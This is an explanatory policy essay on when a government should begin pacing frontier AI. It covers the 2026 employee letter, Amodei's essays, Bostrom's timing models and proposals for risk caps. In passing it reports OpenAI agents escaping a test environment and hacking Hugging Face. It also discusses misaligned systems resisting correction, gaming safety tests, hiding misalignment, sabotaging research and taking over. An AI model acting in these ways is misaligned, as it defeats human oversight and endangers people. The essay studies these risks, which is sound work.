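# When a government should begin pacing frontier AI development, and what should trigger it

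## What pacing means and how the timing question arose

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping development, so that safety research and public oversight can keep up. The word became common in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the tools for it. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, wrote that the slowdown should begin. President Trump's administration wants no slowdown, while a large group of scientists and public figures wants governments to prohibit the most powerful systems. Much of their disagreement is about whether a government should start now, later, or once certain signs appear.

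A pause is stricter than pacing. It temporarily stops work that advances frontier capabilities, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. A permanent ban would have no end date and no such condition. An open-ended prohibition falls between the two. Its supporters would lift it once they were satisfied about safety, so it could last for decades. In practice, these categories can overlap. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing would not stop model training, and would only require companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. But if a company had to wait three months for that confirmation before training its next model, it would be under a pause during that time.

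A government that wants to influence the pace of frontier AI development can do three separate things. It can require companies to disclose what they are training, how they test it and what has gone wrong. It can build the means to slow development, such as legal powers, trained inspectors, agreements with other states, and technical methods for checking that everyone keeps to a limit. And it can impose a slowdown. People who argue about "when to start" often have different steps in mind. Disclosure rules impose a fairly small burden and a legislature can repeal them, whereas a slowdown delays products and research that people want, so someone can consistently want disclosure today and a slowdown only under conditions that may never arise.

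In the United States, even the first of these was still partly a proposal in mid-2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two congressmen put forward on 23 July, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The administration already had some power over releases. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer, and that officials made OpenAI stagger the release of another. Holding back a release keeps a model from customers but does not stop the developer from training a successor or using the withheld model to help train it.

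### Frontier models and the fear of losing control

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's vast number of internal values to make better predictions more likely. Developers then reward the model for answers that people prefer and for tasks it completes correctly. Training takes so much computation, known as training compute, that only a handful of companies work at the frontier. Developers have also learned to let models use computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report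 2026* (2026), these "reasoning systems" perform better, particularly in mathematics, coding and science.

Developers shape a model's behaviour through rewards and then test the result, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. This leaves room for misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The mismatch may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or ability. When signing the July 2026 letter, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

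Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, makes this more urgent. The pace of AI research has always depended on how fast people work. If models take over much of the designing and training, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to examine any of them. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*. Anthropic nonetheless said then that the industry had not reached recursive self-improvement, by which it meant a system designing and training a better one by itself, and might never reach it. Amodei, using the term more loosely, wrote three months later that it was starting to happen, so some of the disagreement over whether it has begun is about how to define it.

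An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. The argument for counting loss of control as one starts from the claim that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off or rewrites the goal. A capable misaligned system is therefore likely to resist correction, and if it also outmatches people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it may succeed. People could not then learn from the failure and try again, as engineers usually can after a bridge collapses. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reject the first step because they see no reason for a machine to have any drive to preserve itself.

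The fear is common inside the industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement, printed in Time, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of the likelihood vary widely. In 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of the danger, described experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. This is his impression, not a survey result, but even a 2% chance would be an extraordinary risk to run.

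### Why the decision falls to governments

If the people building these systems are worried, they could presumably slow down on their own. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made this complaint about the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop."

The usual reply is that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory problem named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If there are two developers, both would be safer if both slowed down. But a developer that slows alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rival, and the dangerous system is still built, perhaps a little later and by a less careful company. So each one races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if both had slowed. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026 when it cautioned that a pause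 by a single company would have limited impact.

The prisoner's dilemma may be too bleak a model, though. In that dilemma, each player gains by racing even when certain that the other will slow, so a promise to slow is useless without a penalty for breaking it. Many of those who signed the July letter seem to face a milder problem, because they would gladly slow if they could be sure that everyone else was slowing too. Trustworthy verification might be nearly enough for them, while others, with more to gain from taking the lead, would need enforcement. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies would need enforcement, but a government can supply both enforcement and verification.

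Sinofsky has a point about short pauses. OpenAI paused some of its own training in July after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a firm can survive a temporary halt. But it can't force other firms to halt too, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on a speed. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named antitrust as one of the obstacles when signing.

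The debate also covers who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signatory, wanted democratic processes to set the pace. Wolfe argued that governments should begin with transparency about training and internal use, since voters and officials can't decide about what they can't see. Wolfe also wanted governments to start building the capacity for verifiable international coordination at the same time, even if nobody ever uses it.

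Countries face the same problem, and there is no government above them to solve it. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks a deal could begin with just the United States and China and still be useful. That would be much easier than a global deal, but each country would still have to believe that the other was complying.

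### From a six-month pause to tools for pacing

The demand for a slowdown first drew wide attention with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Research on other systems and the use of products already on the market could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

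OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. The letter's signatories quoted this, agreed, and added, "That point is now." No leading developer paused in response, and no government intervened.

On 22 October 2025 the same organisation released a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Instead of lasting a set number of months, the prohibition would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the call was for a global ban and no longer for a temporary pause. The organisers counted almost 65,000 signatories within weeks, including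 eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice (Future of Life Institute, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*). The total later passed 134,000.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, critics including Ball objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work, and the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus could prompt people to work out the detail. The objection is serious because a government persuaded by the statement would still not have known what to measure or whom to inspect.

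On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories were all employees of AI companies, followed on 28 July. They wrote that the leading firms believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

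The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this was the key to the letter's success, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. The signatories' comments support this. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed while opposing any stop, and promised to fight against an endless pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed believing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Ball, who had criticized the 2025 statement as vague, signed because this letter addressed what that statement had left out. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought there should be a plan for carrying one out.

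The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic staff accounted for 533, OpenAI staff for 330, Google staff for 191 and Meta staff for 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Willison (2026) found 1,324 signatures by early August. One rough calculation from LinkedIn headcounts estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers fear, but much weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole.

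The text drew objections from both sides. Some critics suspected established companies of using caution as a pretext to hinder competitors. Every safety letter from a large laboratory draws this accusation, and nobody has proved it in this case. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival laboratories for a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed. Soares found the text far too soft and doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could do much once AI systems were seriously improving themselves.

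In mid-September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for buying extra time. On 29 September, Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies accepted several layers of auditing but were otherwise to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". In November he published a second essay with an outline for legislation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

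### Four answers

By December 2026 there were four main answers to when a government should begin pacing. The signatories of the October 2025 statement would stop development now, at least where it leads towards superintelligence, and Soares largely agrees. Amodei would slow development now, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Ball, Mowshowitz and the text of the July letter favour preparing now and slowing if needed, which requires a trigger that the letter does not name. Trump and the White House adviser David Sacks would not slow development at all and leave safety largely to the companies.

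## What extra time buys at different stages of development

A month of delay improves safety more at some stages of AI development than at others. Safety researchers learn mostly from the systems they can study, so a delay helps them most once those systems resemble the dangerous ones still to come. Amodei used this argument in September 2026 to explain why he wanted a slowdown, although he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He wrote that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He thought slowing down to work on their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

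He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and they spent that time on alignment. The public would also have longer to debate how society should use the technology.

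### The dispute over a 2023 pause

Extra time can be used for more than alignment research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress in making AI safe from the ability to evaluate its risks and the ability to restrain its development. The models of 2023 may have been poor subjects for safety research, but nobody needs a strong model to train inspectors, negotiate with China or work out how to verify what a data centre is doing. That work takes years whatever the models can do. The July 2026 letter still requested US government support for it, more than three years after the first call for a pause.

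Holden Karnofsky, who then directed AI strategy at the funder Open Philanthropy, came close to this reply in his 2023 essay *We're not ready*. He saw a more than 10% chance of AI that transforms society within a few years, and thought that adequate protection could not be ready by then. Securing the companies' information could take years, and alignment might need scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He would have had the world pause at once if it had been up to him, though he was less sure about a partial pause. A commenter on another 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, wanted governments to regulate and stop larger models immediately as a prelude to a global moratorium.

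Theory is a more doubtful use of the extra time. Opponents of the 2023 pause argued that theorists working without capable models had already spent years producing misleading ideas about alignment, and would produce more during a pause. If they were right, Amodei's bacteria comparison applies to theory as well as to experiments.

Governments could have built institutions and verification methods in 2023 while training continued, but mostly they didn't. A pause would have delayed dangerous models, which would have helped only if someone used the time to prepare. The reply to Amodei therefore makes a good case that preparation should have started in 2023, but a weaker one for stopping training that year, particularly for only six months.

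### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long it is worth waiting before launching superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people alive today and treats the launch as a single event.

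His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let m₀ be the yearly rate at which people die without superintelligence, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. If a death rate stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so 40 years of remaining life corresponds to an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, and let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Without a launch, people can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years on average. With one, they can expect (1 − x)·q₁/m₁. Launching therefore gives them more when

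x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Bostrom supposes that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life became longer but no better, a person with 40 years left who cared only about expected years of life would accept any risk of extinction below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence adds. If it added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

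The 97% figure means only that launching is better than never launching. It is not a reason to launch today at a 90% risk if a few years of work could reduce that risk to 10%.

### How long to wait while safety improves

To deal with this, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time. It starts at p₀, and safety work removes a fixed fraction g of whatever remains each year. In continuous time the rate is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk of launching after t years is p₀·e^(−rt). A longer wait means a safer launch, but more people die before it happens. Setting the gain against the loss gives the best moment:

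t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is optimal in the model. Equivalently, the optimal time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) or is already below it. With Bostrom's death rates and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

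Here are some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
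| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and researchers remove only 1% of it a year, waiting loses more lives to other causes than it saves by making the launch safer, so launching without delay is best in the model. If they remove 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile, but the risk falls to about 1% within 20 months and further delay adds little safety. Long delays are best at rates in between, where each year still reduces the risk by a useful amount and the work takes many years.

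In the model, a government that reran this calculation every year would not postpone forever, because the rule is to launch once risk falls to a certain level, and the actual risk keeps falling towards it. In practice, though, Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them may have its own reasons to delay the launch for decades more.

Bostrom then adds three assumptions about how people value their lives. A 3% yearly discount makes distant years count for less, a quality weight makes life after superintelligence twice as good, and a curved utility function makes extra years worth less to someone who already has many. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the recommended wait stays fairly stable, moving from 9.4 years to 11.3, then 6.7, then 8.4 as he adds each one. With 1% progress, the recommendation goes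 from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years, back to an immediate launch, and then to a wait of 4.4 years. The model therefore gives little guidance if safety research is slow, because the answer depends on assumptions about people's preferences that nobody can settle.

Even where the answer is stable, the "optimal" launch is very dangerous. In the version with all three additions, assuming 10% yearly progress and an initial risk of 50%, the best plan is still to launch with about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

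### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the analysis so far, a month of waiting removes the same fraction of the risk whenever it comes. Bostrom's next model, which is the most relevant to when to slow down, drops that assumption. It divides the future into the periods before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI undefined, but the term roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

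During phase 1, before that point, researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will carry over. In phase 2 they have the real system. They can test it under controlled conditions, change it, and put it to work on its own safety. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" from this, followed by diminishing returns, so he splits phase 2 into four parts:

- Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years, or about three and a half months, and safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
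- Phase 2b lasts one year, at 25% a year.
- Phase 2c lasts five years, at 5% or 10% a year depending on the scenario.
- Phase 2d goes on indefinitely, at 2% a year.

Phase 1 lasts up to 20 years in his scenarios, and each year of it removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk. At the lower rate, a month of phase 1 removes about 0.4% of the remaining risk, while a month of phase 2a removes about 9.5%, more than twenty times as much. Phase 2a takes under four months in total and cuts the risk by 30%, while five years of phase 1 at the lower rate cut it by 23%.

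With numbers like these, pausing late works best in the model. If AGI were available today and phase 2c brought 5% progress a year, the best pause would last 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. These pauses end exactly when phases 2a, 2b and 2c do, because the planner stops waiting when progress slows down, at times Bostrom chose. His results support pausing for as long as the windfall lasts, but they are not evidence that a real windfall would last 16 months.

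In the model, hurrying can also be the best plan. In one scenario AGI is five years away by default, the initial risk is 50% and phase 1 brings 5% progress a year. A planner who could control the speed of development would do best to skip phase 1, get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. If the initial risk is 80%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI capability and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

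Bostrom's argument and Amodei's proposal to slow down now both hold that time is worth most when researchers have the right systems to study, but they differ over when that happens. Bostrom's windfall starts when AGI is ready to deploy. Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough to learn from, and in November he called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". If he is right, part of the windfall comes before AGI does, and slowing down now follows from Bostrom's own reasoning. A government choosing between the two positions needs to know how well safety results on current models carry over to later ones, which neither the bacteria comparison nor the phase model can establish.

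### When tests can change the plan

All of these calculations assume that the planner knows the initial risk, but no government does. Bostrom's last model therefore assumes that when AGI arrives, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time.

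The planner updates its risk estimate after each test using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The estimate averages 50% at the start. At the phase 2a rate, the first test comes after a little over two months, when safety work has lowered the average to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. One such result can matter more than a year of ordinary safety work.

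Mathematicians call this a partially observed Markov decision process, a series of choices by someone who can't see the true state of things and has to infer it from evidence. A computer solves it by working backwards from the last possible decision. The solution is a policy, which specifies whether to launch or keep waiting for every combination of date and test results. This works better than any single launch date, which would have to be the same for safe and dangerous systems. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and phase 2c brings 5% progress a year, under this policy a system with a true initial risk of 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a risk of 99% after 8.9 years.

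Tests can lead the planner to launch later or sooner. In that scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If phase 2c brings 10% progress instead, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises slightly. The planner does better in both cases because it delays the systems that need more time.

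The tests in this model can identify a terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also assumes that systems don't game the tests, so a dangerous system fails as often as it should. If a system recognised a test and behaved well until it was over, its results would no longer reflect its risk, and the planner would grow more confident with every pass. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Amodei has described a policy of this general kind, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade the company.

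### Whose future counts

Bostrom's short delays depend on his counting only people now alive. Waiting harms them because, on his assumptions, 2.5% of them die each year. Humanity as a whole would survive those deaths, so its risk from waiting is that some other disaster, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first.

Damon Binder worked out the timing for that case in 2021, and Bostrom cites the result. Binder's model maximises the probability that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well. Waiting reduces the chance of surviving until the launch, because each year carries some risk of extinction from other causes, but safety work raises the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a good launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the yearly extinction risk,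 and the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal. For example, if the chance of a good launch is 90% and rises by one percentage point a year, it is growing by about 1.1% a year, so waiting is worthwhile unless the yearly extinction risk exceeds 1.1%.

Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and that researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, Binder's condition is met when the launch risk falls to just under 1%, which takes almost 38 years. In Bostrom's original model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If the background risk is 1% a year, perhaps because existing AI has already made the world more dangerous, Binder's wait shrinks to about 17 years. The condition also suggests that a government that fears its own destruction in a war may rationally launch earlier than would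 be good for everyone else, because it faces a higher background risk than humanity does.

In 2003 Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk and future generations count. He had planned to include that perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but left it out to limit the paper's length, and he warns in the preface that the work "might never get done".

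The omission angered the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long counted Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a moral view Bostrom need not hold. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the first analysis while leaving the second for a future that may never come.

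Häggström also objects that the model maximises people's well-being and leaves out most of what they want. He expects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Other critics made a similar point about parents who want their children to outlive them, and people who want the world to go on. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but only for those already alive, and he thinks it roughly cancels out because the old care about the young and the young care about the old.

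Better arithmetic cannot resolve the objection about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. His comparison to surgery makes the omission more obvious, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

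In discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its moral view all things considered, but had worked out its consequences because it could be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future, so his model may describe how states actually decide better than Binder's does. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the delays get even shorter, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. A government that accepts all this still has to decide how much extinction matters beyond the deaths of those alive when it happens. If it decides that extinction matters a lot beyond those deaths, the advice to be swift loses most of its support.

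### Whether a pause can wait until the end

Bostrom's "slow to berth" advice assumes that someone will be able to pause at that stage. He would prefer that the leading developer use some of its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at only a few months, and the optimal pause in his own model is often more than a year. Governments would have to impose the rest of the pause, and by then they may have lost the ability to do so. So even a government that accepts Bostrom's timing has a reason to prepare well before phase 2, while letting development continue.

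Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the same weakness, noting in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, which hurts if the catcher moves too early and is impossible if the catcher moves too late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, instead compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow the car, but Häggström thinks a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop. The analogy leaves out competing developers and people who urgently need AI's benefits, but it shows that a late pause requires some way to detect the danger in advance.

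Bostrom's model also assumes that AGI poses no danger until it is launched. In phase 2, researchers test a finished system and use it to speed up their own work, and the model treats this as perfectly safe. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were also being tested at the time, and they were far weaker than AGI. If a system can cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory, the months when researchers learn the most are also dangerous, and moving quickly to AGI brings that danger forward. Models that limit the monthly risk during development account for this better.

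Researchers would plausibly learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but the 70% rate behind the windfall is an assumption, and the case for hurrying depends on it. If safety progressed at the same rate before and after AGI, a year of delay would remove the same share of the risk in either phase, and there would be no reason to save the delay for the end. A highly capable misaligned system might even be harder to study than a weak one, because it may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, as Häggström warns in a different context.

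Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that a short burst of work would be enough at any stage. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the safety work. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. On this view, saving the delay for the most productive months matters less because the world will need as much time as it can get.

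Bostrom writes that his calculations don't on their own support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early could use up the public's patience, and one meant to be brief could become a permanent ban.

The time a restriction gains can also differ from its length. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Holding back a pretraining run for six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. These are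 median figures from a model with wide uncertainty, but they fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to use. A government that also wants that extra time would need a much longer waiting period or a stronger kind of limit.

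## When a slowdown must start to keep risk under a limit

A government could also limit the danger directly by capping the chance of catastrophe each developer may run in any month. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the July 2026 letter, lists such a cap as one of four options for slowing American companies without waiting for a deal with China. The economist Li Gan modeled the proposal mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to find out what the cap would require. In the model, the date by which a slowdown must start depends mostly on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

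### The AI Futures Project's four options

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The group thinks the US government could do this today with very little preparation, but sees it mainly as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

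A second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the whole cost, while its competitors would also benefit from the results. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

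The third option would let companies use a model to help with AI research only after some time had passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. This slows research most when models are improving fastest. It also delays the point at which a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to serve its own goals.

Under the fourth option, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over some coming period, and the government would cap it, for example at 1% a month. A company could go as fast as it liked while its estimated risk stayed below the cap, so it would have a reason to pick safer designs even if they were less efficient, and to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. The AI Futures Project thinks a cap would be the best of the four options if governments ran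 it well. But a cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would pressure them, and a hostile government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule about shares of computing power.

The group recommends working through the options in this order, using only one of the middle two. It objects to fixed shares mainly because they add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. It wants the delay to come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable models could help with the safety work.

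To illustrate the cap, the group considers the takeoff from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outdoes top human experts at almost every intellectual task. It supposes that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap might lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and is very uncertain about all of them. It also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

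China limits how long the slowdown can last. The group estimates that America leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan treats the risk of catastrophe as a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time. If H is the total, the probability of a catastrophe is

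P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386, and a 40% probability to 0.511.

For the same total H, a longer slowdown requires a lower monthly cap. An H of 0.511 spread over three companies and 18 months is about 0.95% per company per month, which fits the AI Futures Project's 1%. If a year of delay stretches the takeoff to 30 months, the same total allows each company only about 0.6% a month.

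Gan then divides the hazard in two. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accrues every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues with every unit of capability gained. Slowing down doesn't reduce step hazard, because the same steps still have to happen. Suppose a gain in capability takes 10 months, the models along the way carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps together carry a hazard of 0.1. H is then 0.2, and the risk is 18%. At half the speed, the steps still contribute 0.1, but the state hazard lasts 20 months and contributes 0.2, so the risk rises to 26%.

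Economists have used the same distinction to argue for faster progress. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study technology in general and find that when danger depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. When the steps themselves are dangerous, they assume that the danger per unit of time is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. The total danger of a given advance is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, perhaps because rushed developers skip tests, halving the speed halves the danger. In the paper's 2025 version, they conclude that once any risky technology exists, the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may well be high.

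This is a serious challenge to pacing, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which the challenge fails. If protective policies and tools improve over time regardless of what happens to other technology, accelerating can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. People who want to slow AI development are betting that the world is more like this case, with safety researchers making progress while capabilities stand still or advance slowly.

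Gan builds that bet into the model by adding a stock of safety knowledge, S. If F is capability and v is the speed at which it grows, the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S)

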